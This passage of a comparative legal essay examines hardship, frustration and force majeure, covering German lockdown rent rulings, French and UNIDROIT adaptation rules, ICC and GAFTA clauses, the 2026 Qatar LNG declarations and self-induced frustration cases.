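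That rule does not help an oil supplier when prices triple, because the oil is now worth three times as much to the buyer too. The supplier's complaint is that its cost far exceeds the contract price, so it needs section 313. Rösler describes the earlier rule as dealing with grossly inefficient exchanges and section 313 as dealing with grossly unfair ones.

The Federal Court of Justice, the Reichsgericht's successor, ruled on almost exactly that case in 1978. During the 1973 oil crisis, an importer refused to keep supplying a city unless it paid more. The court held that the importer had agreed to a fixed price and had failed to build up reserves when it could see the crisis coming. The contract also had only about two and a half months left. Puelinckx wrote in 1986 that a German judge would "certainly" have amended the Suez contracts. This decision makes that doubtful, since a shipowner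 who quoted a fixed price during a political crisis looks rather like the importer.

### A clothes shop in lockdown

The pandemic led the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) to read the section much more generously in *XII ZR 8/21* (2022). A retailer had leased a shop in Saxony in 2013 to sell textiles and everyday goods, and by 2020 the rent was €7,854 a month. The state ordered most shops to close, and this one stayed shut from 19 March to 19 April 2020. The retailer paid no rent for April.

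The regional court in Chemnitz ordered the tenant to pay the whole month's rent. The appeal court in Dresden halved the rent for the 32 days of closure. According to DLA Piper (2022), the appeal court thought an equal split was fair because neither side had caused or foreseen the disruption. After crediting the tenant's overpayment for March, it ordered the tenant to pay €3,720.09. Both sides appealed.

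The BGH turned to section 313 after rejecting two arguments that would have excused the tenant altogether. The closure was not a defect in the premises, and the landlord had not failed to provide them, since it had handed over a usable shop and never promised that the state would let the shop open.

The court thought most of the conditions were easily met. When they signed in 2013, neither side expected a pandemic to close shops across the country. Such expectations form what German lawyers call the "large" basis of a contract, the assumption that no revolution, war, hyperinflation or natural disaster will overturn the social order in which the parties are dealing. The court also assumed that honest parties who had foreseen a closure would have provided for some rent adjustment rather than leave the tenant to carry the whole loss.

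That assumption is questionable. Landlords with plenty of applicants do leave tenants with such risks, and the landlord in *Canary Wharf* had refused even a break clause. The court asked what "honest" parties would have agreed, which was partly a question of what would have been fair.

The landlord relied on a term that denied the tenant any rent reduction or damages in the event of floods "or other catastrophes". The BGH held that judges must interpret risk-shifting terms narrowly, and that this one dealt only with claims for defects and damages. An English court might well have read it in the landlord's favour.

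A commercial tenant normally bears the risk that its business will not make money, even when a new regulation is the cause. But the BGH treated the lockdown as a general risk of life that the lease had not assigned to either party. The state had closed shops to keep people apart, for reasons unrelated to this tenant's business or building.

This did not entitle the tenant to a reduction. The court held that the appeal judges had been wrong to halve the rent automatically, because section 313 requires a judge to weigh the circumstances of each case. It listed some that matter:

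- how much turnover the tenant lost at this particular shop, whatever the rest of its group earned
- what it did, or could have done, to limit its losses
- any state aid or insurance money it received, though not loans, which it would have to repay
- the landlord's own interests

The tenant must prove its losses, but it does not have to be close to bankruptcy. If it claims it received no state aid, it must show that it applied without success, or the court will treat it as having received the money. The BGH noted that this tenant had paid its rent in full for the rest of 2020, which made it less obvious that paying for April would have been intolerable. It sent the case back to the court in Dresden.

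The court was right about the wording of the section, since automatically halving the rent ignores whether the particular tenant lost anything. A supermarket chain with one closed clothes shop and a family with no other income would both pay 50 per cent. But the case also shows how much litigation individual treatment can require. Three courts had heard this dispute over one month's rent in less than two years, and the parties still had no figure. A flat rate would have let other landlords and tenants settle without a trial, as the 15 per cent rate for mortgages had done.

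### Water and gas in France

France long had one rule for private contracts and another for public ones. The leading private case is *Canal de Craponne*, which the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, decided in 1876. Adam de Craponne had agreed in 1560 and 1567 to supply water from his canal in Provence to irrigate local land, for three sols per plot of 190 ares. Three centuries later, that fee came to 15 centimes and no longer covered the cost of maintaining the canal.

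An appeal court in Aix raised the fee to 30 centimes for the years from 1834 to 1874 and to 60 centimes after that. The Cour de cassation annulled the increase, holding that judges may never rely on time and circumstances to replace terms that the parties freely accepted, however fair the change seems. A stronger case for revision would be hard to find, because the original fee was 300 years old and even the higher new fee was only four times as much.

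The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, took a different view of public contracts in *Gaz de Bordeaux* (1916). A company held a concession to light the city of Bordeaux. During the First World War, Germany occupied most of the coalfields the company's suppliers relied on, and the price of coal rose from 35 francs a ton in January 1915 to 117 francs in March 1916. The company asked to be relieved of the part of the price above 28 francs, and the city insisted on the contract as written.

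The Conseil d'État accepted neither position. It held that the rise had exceeded the most extreme increase the parties could have contemplated. The company had to keep supplying gas at the old tariff, but the city had to compensate it for part of the loss. If they could not agree on the amount, a lower administrative court would set it. In later practice the public side has generally borne about nine-tenths of such losses.

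The usual justification is that the public needs the service to continue, as when a city depends on gas for lighting while its supplier seeks better terms. Puelinckx doubts this is the whole explanation, because the administrative courts also compensated contractors who had already finished the work. He suggests the courts may just have thought compensation was fair. If so, it is not clear why the owners of the Craponne canal deserved less.

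### Article 1195

In 2016 the French government rewrote the civil code's rules on contracts, and Article 1195 ended the rule in *Canal de Craponne* for contracts made on or after 1 October of that year. It applies if a change that was unforeseeable at formation makes performance excessively onerous for a party that had not agreed to bear the risk. The procedure is as follows:

1. The disadvantaged party asks the other to renegotiate, and keeps performing during the talks.
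2. If the other side refuses or the talks fail, they may agree to end the contract, on a date and terms of their choosing, or jointly ask a judge to adapt it.
3. If they cannot agree on either within a reasonable time, one party alone may ask the judge to revise the contract or end it, on a date and terms that the judge fixes.

The last step was the controversial one, because it lets a court impose terms on an unwilling party. It is also risky for the party that asks for help, since the judge may end a contract that the party only wanted to improve. Both sides therefore have some reason to settle earlier.

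The parties can exclude the article, and lawyers who draft commercial contracts often do. In 2018 Parliament also exempted transactions in securities and financial contracts from it, because their purpose is to allocate the risk of price changes.

### The UNIDROIT rules

The UNIDROIT Principles, which parties can choose to govern their contracts and which arbitrators sometimes consult, cover hardship in three articles. Under Article 6.2.1, a party must ordinarily perform even if doing so has become more onerous.

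Article 6.2.2 defines the exception. An event must have fundamentally altered the equilibrium of the contract, by raising the cost of a party's performance or by reducing the value of what it receives. The event must also meet these conditions:

- It happened, or the disadvantaged party learned of it, after formation.
- That party could not reasonably have taken it into account at formation.
- It was beyond that party's control.
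- That party had not assumed the risk.

Under Article 6.2.3, the disadvantaged party can request renegotiation, but must do so without undue delay and give its reasons. If the parties do not agree within a reasonable time, either may go to court. A court that finds hardship may, if reasonable, end the contract on a date and terms that it fixes, or adapt it "with a view to restoring its equilibrium". According to the official commentary, an adapted price need not cover the whole loss, and a court may instead send the parties back to negotiate or leave the terms as they are.

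None of this settles how large a change has to be. The commentary in the first edition (1994) suggested that a change of 50 per cent or more in the cost or value of performance was likely to be fundamental. Critics thought the figure was arbitrary, and too low for trades where prices often move that much, and the 2004 edition dropped it.

The guide would not have helped the builders at Fareham or the shipowners in *Transatlantic*, whose extra costs were well below 50 per cent. It would have mattered for increases between 50 and 100 per cent, where American courts have refused relief. Whether an increase reaches a fixed figure also depends on which cost is measured. The price of coal in Bordeaux more than tripled, but the cost of producing gas will have risen by less, because the company also had to pay for pipes and workers.

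German judges have used a similar number in one field, ground rent on very long building leases. In the 1980s the Federal Court of Justice allowed increases once consumer prices had risen by more than 150 per cent since signing, by which point the rent had lost over 60 per cent of its value. The test is demanding, and it worked mainly because every such lease had the same problem.

### Steel tubes under the sales convention

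The United Nations convention on the international sale of goods (CISG) has no article on hardship. Under Article 79, a party owes no damages for a failure caused by an "impediment" beyond its control that it could not reasonably have been expected to take into account. In *Scafom v. Lorraine Tubes* (2009), Belgium's Court of Cassation considered whether a price rise could be such an impediment. A Dutch buyer had ordered steel tubes from a French seller under contracts with no clause for adjusting the price. The price of steel then rose unexpectedly by 70 per cent, and the seller wanted to renegotiate, but the buyer refused.

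The court held that changed circumstances can count as an impediment if they were not reasonably foreseeable and clearly made performance disproportionately burdensome. The convention does not provide for renegotiation, so the judges turned to Article 7, under which courts fill gaps by applying the general principles on which the convention is based. They found those principles in the UNIDROIT rules and concluded that the buyer had to renegotiate.

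The second part of that reasoning is weak. Governments adopted the convention in 1980, fourteen years before the first UNIDROIT Principles, so it is not obvious that those model rules are evidence of what the treaty was based on. The CISG Advisory Council, a group of scholars, accepted in its opinion on hardship that Article 79 can cover such cases, but concluded that the convention does not oblige the parties to renegotiate or allow a court to adapt the contract. On that view, a seller facing a 70 per cent rise might be excused from paying damages but could not make the buyer pay more.

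### China and the United Arab Emirates

China's legislature left the doctrine out of its 1999 contract law, and the Supreme People's Court introduced it through an interpretation in 2009. It is now in Article 533 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021. Article 533 requires a significant change in the fundamental conditions of the contract that the parties could not foresee when they made it and that is not an ordinary commercial risk. If continued performance would be clearly unfair to one party, that party may ask to renegotiate. If the parties cannot agree within a reasonable time, either can ask a court or an arbitration body to modify or end the contract according to the principle of fairness.

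The main limit here is the exclusion of "commercial risk", which the Supreme People's Court explained further in 2023. An abnormal price movement can qualify for relief if it results from a policy change or an unusual shift in supply and demand. But parties generally cannot use the article for commodities that trade actively and have long had volatile prices, or for investments such as shares and futures. The court also said that parties cannot exclude the article in advance, whereas French law allows them to exclude its equivalent.

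The United Arab Emirates' new civil code took effect on 1 June 2026. The barrister Martin Khoshdel and a co-author report that it keeps the hardship rule, formerly Article 249, as Article 224. A court can adjust a bargain that has become excessively burdensome if the party that must perform would otherwise suffer heavy loss. Article 236 separately covers impossibility caused by force majeure, which dissolves the contract.

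Dubai's financial centre has its own contract law, so these rules don't cover every contract made in the country. The centre's law excuses a party for an unforeseen impediment, unless the party's obligation is merely to pay money. In April 2026 the centre's Court of Appeal applied that exception to a restaurant tenant that had stopped paying rent and later blamed the Dubai floods. The tenant might not have done much better under the civil code, since it had defaulted before the floods.

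### Should judges set the terms?

Critics of judicial adaptation mostly worry about certainty. A buyer who pays extra for a fixed price is buying protection against rising costs, and a court that later raises the price takes that protection away. The rules are all meant to prevent this by barring relief for risks a party has assumed. But contracts often leave unclear who bears a risk, and the BGH's reading of "other catastrophes" suggests that even an express term may not be enough to settle it.

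Another objection is that judges lack the knowledge to set prices. Defenders of adaptation reply that courts already do similar work, since an English judge may have to fix a reasonable price for building work or decide how much of a deposit a supplier can keep under the 1943 Act. This partly answers the objection, but those sums concern the past. A judge who adapts a contract with ten years to run must choose terms for conditions that nobody yet knows. In the German inflation of 1922, a new price could have been out of date within weeks. Adaptation seems easiest to defend when the disturbance has ended by trial, as with a month of lockdown rent.

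The critics' strongest point, to my knowledge of the arguments on each side, concerns consent.

When a court rewrites a contract, neither side has agreed to the new terms. Asking what they would have agreed to does not help much, because real parties would have haggled, as Lord Reid accepted in *Davis*, and the stronger one would have got more.

The best argument for letting courts rewrite the terms is that ending the contract also favours one party. If the Reichsgericht had enforced the sale of the spinning mill, the buyer would have got his share for about a fifth of its value, but if it had released the seller, the seller would have kept the share and the buyer would have lost a deal he had made in good faith. The American judge in *Alcoa v. Essex* set a new price for much the same reason. Adaptation also protects what the parties have already invested in the contract, and in a case like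 Bordeaux it protects customers who were not party to it.

How often courts adapt contracts is hard to establish, because reported cases leave out settlements and I know of no comprehensive count.

The available evidence suggests that courts rarely rewrite terms for hardship in ordinary commercial disputes. Rösler describes the 1978 oil ruling as applying the doctrine extremely restrictively and notes that ordinary inflation is never enough. Few French judgments revise a price under Article 1195. In 2009 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts that a provincial high court should review any case in which they wanted to use the doctrine.

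Courts have adapted contracts more often after shocks that hit a whole country at once. German courts revalued debts after the hyperinflation. During the pandemic, appeal courts in Berlin and Cologne favoured halving the rent of closed shops before the BGH ruled that out. A German law in force from 31 December 2020 had encouraged such claims by having courts presume that a closure order seriously changed the basis of a commercial lease.

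This pattern weakens the objection about certainty, since a judge in Germany is unlikely to change an ordinary fixed-price business contract. It also limits what adaptation can achieve, because most parties whose costs rise sharply will not get it. Some may still negotiate a better price, since the other side cannot be sure how a court would rule, but those bargains don't appear in the law reports.

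## Clauses that plan for change in advance

Parties who don't want to depend on a judge can write their own relief into the contract. Under English law they must do this to get anything short of discharge, because frustration can only end a contract. But a clause can also reduce a party's protection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that if a force majeure clause deals with an event, English courts generally treat it as the parties' own allocation of that risk, which leaves little room to plead frustration as well.

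The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) publishes model clauses that parties can copy, edit or adopt by name. The force majeure clause in ICC (2020) contains most of the parts lawyers argue about.

### The parts of a clause

A party that wants relief under the clause must prove that an impediment was beyond its reasonable control, that it could not reasonably have foreseen the impediment when the contract was made, and that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the effects. The clause also lists events such as war, sanctions, epidemics, fires and general strikes. If one of these happens, the other side must disprove the first two points, but the party seeking relief must still prove the third. An exporter whose usual port closes because of a war therefore gets no relief if it could easily have used another port.

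The event must also have caused the failure to perform. The ICC clause applies when an event "prevents or impedes" performance, and it excuses a party only to that extent. If a fire destroys one of a supplier's two production lines, the supplier still has to deliver what the other line can make. Many clauses are stricter and apply only if the event prevents performance, so a delay or a higher cost is often not enough.

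The party must then give notice without delay. Its relief runs from the start of the impediment if the notice is prompt, but only from when the notice arrives if it is late. The ICC wanted to stop parties from claiming force majeure only after the other side complains.

Mitigation means taking all reasonable measures to limit the effect of the event. A party with a valid claim may suspend its performance without owing damages, and the other side may suspend the obligations that depend on that performance, such as paying for goods that have not arrived.

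The last part lets either party end the contract if the delay has substantially deprived them of what they could expect from it, and sets a default limit of 120 days. A party that has already benefited from the other's work must pay for that benefit.

### Corn from Ukraine

The outcome of *ADM v Inerco*, which the High Court decided in July 2026, depended on the triggering event and the notice. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *ADM Industries Centers Ltd v Inerco Trade SA* (2026), Inerco agreed in February 2023 to sell ADM about 60,000 tonnes of Ukrainian corn, for shipment to Israel between 15 April and 15 May. The parties used Form 48, a standard contract from the Grain and Feed Trade Association (GAFTA).

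Ukraine was then exporting grain under the Black Sea Grain Initiative, a wartime arrangement that required inspectors, some of them Russian, to check ships on their way to load. On about 7 May the Russian inspectors stopped checking inbound ships that were not Russian. They resumed on 18 May, after the shipment period had ended. Inerco had sent a force majeure notice on 16 May. It offered to ship the corn once inspections resumed, but ADM insisted that the deadline had been 15 May. Inerco treated this as a refusal to continue with the contract and resold the corn.

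The first arbitrators sided with ADM, but GAFTA's Board of Appeal found for Inerco and awarded it about $3.12 million. ADM then appealed to the High Court on points of law.

The clause covered "unforeseeable and unavoidable impediments to transportation or navigation". ADM argued that the stoppage was foreseeable because there had been earlier ones. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Shipment and Extension of Shipment clauses in GAFTA contracts* (2026) reports that the initiative had operated for 288 days with 14 stoppages, 13 of which lasted no more than two days. ADM relied on *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a 1966 case about an oil spill that caught fire in Sydney Harbour. In accident law, harm is foreseeable if there was a real risk of it, even a very small one.

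Paul Stanley KC, sitting as a deputy judge, rejected that test. He held that an event is "unforeseeable" under this clause if, when the contract was formed, its probability was so small that businesses could disregard it. The same clause listed strikes, blockades and terrorism, which are rare but easy to imagine, so it would be odd if the word "unforeseeable" required something nobody could imagine. He also held that an event does not meet the test merely because it is unlikely.

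His reading seems right. Accident law uses foreseeability to decide whether someone should have taken precautions, and a small risk can justify a cheap one. But here it helps decide whether the parties should have dealt with the event in their contract, and nobody can negotiate over every small risk.

It is less clear that the 11-day stoppage passed the test. The judge held only that the Board could rationally find the probability of a stoppage longer than two days negligible, and did not decide the question himself. Fourteen stoppages are a small sample, and the record was even shorter when the parties signed in February. The initiative also depended on cooperation between two countries at war with each other, so a trader might reasonably have expected a long stoppage eventually.

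ADM had more success on the notice requirement. The clause suspended Inerco's obligations "provided that" it gave notice within seven consecutive days of the event. The Board had excused any lateness because ADM had not shown that the delay harmed it. The judge held that "provided that" created a condition precedent, meaning a step a party must take before it has the right. He added that being left unaware of such an event for a long time almost always harms the other side.

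That left the question of when the event began. If it began on 7 May, when inspections stopped, the seven days ended on 14 May and Inerco's notice was two days late. If it began on 9 May, when the stoppage became longer than the ordinary ones, Inerco gave notice on the last possible day. Its claim fails if the event began any earlier. The Board had not decided between the two dates, so the judge sent the question back to it.

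The argument for starting the time limit on 7 May is that inspections stopped only once, on that day. But the Board had found that a two-day stoppage was foreseeable, so the clause did not yet cover the stoppage on 7 May. The law firm Duane Morris objects, in a note on Mondaq, that a time limit should not start before a party could know that the clause applies. That objection is weak here because Inerco would still have had five days left on 9 May. A cautious seller can also send a notice on the first day of any stoppage and withdraw it if the problem passes.

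The judge decided a smaller point in Inerco's favour. Another clause let the seller extend the shipment period by up to eight days in return for a lower price. He held that those days would be added to the end of the force majeure extension, 13 June, not to the original deadline of 15 May. Clyde & Co explains that this affects the date for assessing damages.

The two standard clauses compare as follows:

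| | ICC force majeure clause | GAFTA Form 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general definition, plus a list of presumed events | A list of events, including unforeseeable impediments to navigation |
| Notice | Without delay | Within seven consecutive days |
| Late notice | Relief starts when the notice arrives | No relief |
| Ending the contract | Either party, after 120 days by default | The buyer, if the event lasts 21 days beyond the shipment period |

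The ICC rule on late notice is more lenient, but it might not have saved Inerco. If an arbitrator had decided that nine days was too slow, relief would have started only on 16 May, the day after the deadline.

### Payment in the wrong currency

In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered how much a party with a duty to mitigate must accept to keep the contract going. MUR, a shipowner, had agreed in 2016 to carry monthly loads of bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for two years, and RTI had agreed to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which was likely to delay dollar payments.

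MUR suspended the shipments. The force majeure clause covered only events that the affected party could not overcome by reasonable endeavours. RTI offered to pay in euros, which MUR's bank could convert into dollars on receipt, and to cover any loss MUR suffered, but MUR refused.

The arbitrators and a majority of the Court of Appeal thought MUR should have accepted, but the High Court and a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024) explains that reasonable endeavours are meant to keep the contract going on its own terms. MUR had a right to dollars, and a party does not give up a valuable right unless the contract clearly requires it. The judges also wanted a predictable rule, and RTI's approach would have required courts to investigate whether a substitute achieved the same result and whether it harmed the other side.

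The rule is easy to apply, but it can be harsh. MUR would have had dollars in its account and no loss. A shipowner that wants to leave a contract because freight rates have risen could rely on an obstacle that its customer is willing to remove. The best answer is that the parties can write a different rule. In 2016, RTI could have asked for a term allowing payment in another currency if sanctions blocked dollars.

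### Gas from Qatar

The largest recent test of force majeure clauses began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. Qatar supplies about a fifth of the world's exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), all of which passes through the strait, according to Reuters' *Gas giant QatarEnergy throttles LNG supply by declaring force majeure* (2026). State-owned QatarEnergy stopped production on 2 March after attacks on its plants and declared force majeure within days. Petroleum companies in Kuwait and Bahrain also declared force majeure, according to Sweetcrude Reports.

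QatarEnergy attributed the halt in production to the attacks on its plants, but an analyst told Riviera that it had to stop once ships could not cross the strait, because its storage tanks would have filled up. Which cause was responsible will matter when the strait reopens. Missile strikes later in March damaged two of the 14 production units, and S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026) puts the loss at about 17 per cent of export capacity. That damage could excuse a partial shortfall for years, but not a complete failure to deliver.

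Companies that resell Qatari gas had a harder problem because they had their own customers to supply. Shell, the world's largest LNG trader, declared force majeure to its clients, according to Reuters' *Shell declares force majeure to clients who buy Qatari LNG* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. GIIGNL's *Petronet LNG declares force majeure to offtakers* (2026) reports that the Indian importer Petronet did the same to three large buyers. One of them, GAIL, then considered cutting supplies to its own customers.

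An intermediary that receives a declaration can pass it on only if its own sales contract has a clause that covers the event and the intermediary meets that clause's notice period and standard of causation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that contracts in a supply chain often don't match.

The outcome can also depend on whether the contract specifies the source of the gas. If a trader has promised Qatari gas and Qatar cannot ship any, the event has prevented performance. If it has promised gas from any source, it can usually buy from someone else at a higher price, like the seller in *Taylor* who promised a hundred barrels of turpentine. Similarly, under the ICC clause, a party that blames a third party it engaged to perform the contract must show that the conditions for force majeure are met for both of them, so proving that missiles hit its supplier would not be enough.

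An intermediary without cover must buy replacement gas or pay damages, which are usually the difference between the contract price and the replacement cost. Some companies in this position default because they expect damages to cost less than performing.

Buyers may need relief too. Argus reports that Petronet, which has to send tankers to Qatar to collect its gas, served a force majeure notice on QatarEnergy concerning those tankers. Bracewell (2026), an American law firm, notes that parties in areas of active conflict sometimes exclude war from force majeure, so the seller bears that risk and is liable even if fighting prevents delivery.

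QatarEnergy kept extending its notices. By the end of August it had exported 18 cargoes, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026). In November the Polish energy company Orlen became the first customer to cancel a contract, according to The National's *Poland’s Orlen becomes first buyer to cancel QatarEnergy LNG contract* (2026). The contract covered a million tonnes a year until 2034. Under the ICC's default limit of 120 days, Orlen could have cancelled in early July.

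### When talks fail

A force majeure clause probably won't help the manufacturer whose €100 part now costs €200 to make, because it can still make the part. The ICC's hardship clause is for cases like this. Its conditions are close to UNIDROIT's, but performance must have become "excessively onerous", and the manufacturer must also prove that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the event or its consequences. Both sides must then negotiate new terms within a reasonable time.

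The ICC offers three alternative endings in case they do not agree, and the parties choose one when they sign:

- **3A:** The party in hardship may end the contract. It cannot ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt the terms unless the other side consents.
- **3B:** Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt the contract or end it.
- **3C:** Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to end the contract, but not to adapt it.

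The choice affects the talks. Under 3A the manufacturer can threaten to leave, so a buyer who badly needs the part may offer close to €200. The buyer can argue that the manufacturer had no right to leave, but only after losing its supply. Under 3C the threat is weaker because a judge must first agree that the hardship is real. Under 3B both sides will probably bargain around the price they expect a judge to set, perhaps €150.

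Option 3B comes closest to the German and French rules. The ICC suggests making the judge's task easier by inviting each side to propose changes as a starting point, though each will propose the terms that suit it best.

None of the endings defines "excessively onerous", so parties who want certainty have to add a figure or a formula. They can also avoid much of the dispute over hardship by agreeing that the price will adjust before either party reaches that point.

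### Prices that move and buyers who can leave

Price indexation links the price to a published number, such as the price of crude oil or a consumer price index. It works automatically, so nobody has to prove hardship or reach an agreement. But the index may not follow the cost that changes, as Alcoa found when the price of electricity rose much faster than wholesale prices.

Orlen had two QatarEnergy contracts of about the same size. According to PortNews' *Polish energy group ORLEN terminates QatarEnergy LNG deal over failed deliveries*, it cancelled the one linked to oil prices and kept the one linked to gas prices. Orlen gave the failed deliveries as its reason. But if QatarEnergy was failing to deliver under both contracts, that doesn't explain why Orlen ended only one, and the price formula may have mattered too.

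Periodic price review lets the parties reopen the price formula itself, either at fixed intervals or when the market has shifted. Long-term European gas contracts often allow a review every few years, and if the parties cannot agree, arbitrators decide. In 2013, arbitrators ordered Gazprom to repay part of what the German utility RWE had paid for gas since 2010, and changed the oil-based price formula to include gas market prices. A review clause usually requires a much smaller change than a hardship clause because the parties expect the market to move.

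Material-adverse-change clauses are common in company takeovers, where months can pass between signing and completion. They let the buyer refuse to complete if the target company's business deteriorates badly enough in that time. They do not adjust the price, although a buyer can use one as leverage to renegotiate.

The leading case is *Akorn v. Fresenius*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2018. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share, or about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation then fell by 55 per cent over the year, largely because new competitors entered the market for its main products. Fresenius also found that Akorn's laboratory data were unreliable, which made Akorn's assurances about complying with drug regulation untrue. Fresenius terminated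 the agreement in April 2018, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled for Fresenius. Earlier Delaware cases required a decline that would last for years rather than months, and he found no sign that Akorn's decline would soon end. The agreement put the risk of industry-wide trouble on Fresenius, the buyer, unless that trouble hurt Akorn disproportionately, and left Akorn with the risks of its own business. He estimated that the regulatory problems would cost about $900 million, or 21 per cent of the company's value, and held that they also justified termination.

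Akorn argued that Fresenius had known about the risk of competition when it signed. Laster rejected this argument because the clause made no exception for known risks. A buyer can therefore have a right to leave over an event it foresaw, whereas under the ICC and GAFTA clauses foreseeability can defeat the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision that December. No Delaware court had released a buyer on this ground before. Earlier buyers had failed because their targets had suffered only a few bad months or a problem that was small compared with the price.

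### A customer who can change the order

The clauses so far respond to events that neither side wanted. The United States government also uses a clause that lets it change the work because its own needs have changed. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, contains a standard version for fixed-price supply contracts. Under FAR's *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* (2026), the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government, may order changes in writing at any time. The changes must be within the general scope of the contract and can concern only:

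- drawings, designs or specifications for goods made specially for the government
- the method of shipment or packing
- the place of delivery

The supplier cannot refuse. In return, if the change affects the cost of the work or the time it takes, the government must make an "equitable adjustment" to the price, the delivery schedule or both. The adjustment can also lower the price if the change saves money.

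Suppose a company agrees to make 1,000 radios for an agency at $500 each, and the agency then orders a better battery that adds $40 to the cost of each radio. The company should get the $40 and a reasonable profit on it. But if it had bid too low and was already losing $20 on each radio, it still bears that loss, because the adjustment covers only the change.

Changes must stay within the general scope of the contract, which protects the supplier. An agency that ordered radios cannot use the clause to demand radar stations, even if it offers to pay for them. American courts call such an order a cardinal change and treat it as a breach of contract. The list of permitted changes also leaves out quantity, so the agency cannot order twice as many radios under this clause.

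The supplier normally has 30 days from receiving the order to claim an adjustment. If the two sides cannot agree on the amount, the contracting officer decides, and the supplier can challenge the decision before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The supplier must carry on with the changed work until the dispute is over, so a small supplier may have to pay for an expensive change itself in the meantime.

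## Who may invoke relief and who decides

Like the federal changes clause, any form of relief must specify who may claim it, whether the claimant may stop performing in the meantime, and who decides whether the claim is valid.

The European Medicines Agency kept these steps apart by announcing its position before Brexit without claiming that the lease was already over. According to the High Court, the landlord then asked for a declaration that the lease would continue, because the uncertainty affected it and its lenders. The court expedited the trial so that both sides would have an answer before Britain's planned departure.

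The charterer of a small tanker, the *Sea Angel*, took more of a risk. It stopped paying hire of $13,000 a day and claimed a month later that the charter had ended, but the courts eventually held that it had not.

### Five trawlers and three licences

A party cannot get relief from a change it caused itself, which lawyers call self-induced frustration. Lord Wright (1935) gave the leading decision in *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* for the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Canada.

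Maritime National Fish ran five trawlers, including the *St. Cuthbert*, which it hired from Ocean Trawlers. All five fished with otter trawls, a kind of net that Canadian law allowed only under licence. In 1933 the fisheries minister agreed to license three trawlers and asked the company which ones it wanted. The company left out the *St. Cuthbert*, then told Ocean Trawlers that the charter no longer bound it because it could not lawfully fish with that ship.

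The company won at trial but lost both appeals. Lord Wright reasoned that it could have had a licence for the *St. Cuthbert* by asking for one, so "it was their hand that guided the hand of the Minister". He thought it did not matter why the company had preferred the other ships. He said that frustration must not result from the "act or election" of the party that relies on it.

### Two barges and a drilling rig

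The choice in the trawler case looks free, while the one in *The Super Servant Two* was much less so. Lord Justice Bingham gave the Court of Appeal's main judgment in that case, *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (1990).

Wijsmuller, a specialist carrier, agreed in 1980 to bring the drilling rig *Dan King* from Japan to the North Sea in the summer of 1981. Wijsmuller could use either of two barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It intended to use the second, but that barge sank in the Zaire River on 29 January 1981 while unloading another rig. The first barge had other bookings, and on about 16 February Wijsmuller told the rig's owner, Lauritzen, that it would use neither.

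The court held that the sinking had not frustrated the contract, even if Wijsmuller had not been negligent. Casemine's case summary, *Lauritzen A/A v. Wijsmuller BV*, explains that Wijsmuller could still have used the other barge. Its decision not to do so broke the chain of causation between the sinking and the failure to carry the rig.

Critics find this harsh. On Wijsmuller's account, which the court assumed to be true, the lost barge still had four voyages to make. The surviving barge took on one of those cargoes as well as its own, so three customers were going to lose their transport whatever Wijsmuller did. Any customer it turned away could say that Wijsmuller had chosen to do so. If Wijsmuller had owned one barge and signed one contract, the sinking would have excused it completely. American sales law is more lenient because it lets a seller in this position divide what is left fairly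 among its customers.

One reply is that Wijsmuller decided how many contracts to sign. It had also kept the right to use either barge, which gave it flexibility and gave Lauritzen some reason to think that losing one would not matter. If the contract had named only *Super Servant Two*, Wijsmuller would have had much the same defence as the owners of the burned music hall.

Another reply depends on the rule that frustration takes effect at the moment of the event. On 29 January the *Dan King* could still have travelled on the other barge, and it lost its place only because of what Wijsmuller decided afterwards. This explains the result under the existing rule but doesn't show that the rule is good. Parliament could excuse carriers who share out their remaining capacity fairly. It would need to set some order of priority, perhaps by date of contract, because a rig can't be divided.

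The more practical reply is that a carrier can protect itself with a clause. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, a commentary on the case, draws this lesson. Wijsmuller had a clause that let it cancel for a long list of reasons, including accidents at sea. The trial judge had ruled that it could rely on the clause if it had not been negligent, and Lauritzen did not appeal that point. So the clause could give Wijsmuller the relief that the general law refused. This is a good answer to a specialist carrier with lawyers, but less so to a small firm that trades on a one-page order form.

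Wijsmuller could not rely on the clause if its own negligence had sunk the barge. The wording was wide enough to cover negligence, but Bingham noticed that nearly all the listed events, such as wars and canal closures, were outside the carrier's control. He also thought it made little commercial sense for Lauritzen to bear the risk of the carrier's carelessness. Lauritzen would have had to pay 40 per cent of the price to cancel, whereas Wijsmuller claimed the right to cancel without paying anything.

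### What counts as fault

Wijsmuller argued that negligence should defeat frustration only if it was deliberate or broke a duty owed to the other side. The court rejected that and asked more broadly whether the event was within the party's control or responsibility. A carrier may owe its customer no duty to look after a barge months before the voyage, but if it loses the barge through carelessness, it still cannot claim frustration.

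The limits of this rule are unsettled. In a 1942 House of Lords case, one judge contrasted a man who deliberately sinks his own ship with a singer who loses her voice by sitting in a draught. It is not clear that the singer's carelessness should deprive her of the defence.

The same case settled who has to prove fault. A ship had exploded before its voyage, and nobody could find out why. The Lords excused the owners because a party relying on frustration has to prove only the event and its effect. The other side must prove that the party relying on frustration was at fault, so relief is still available when the cause is unknown.

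### When the parties saw it coming

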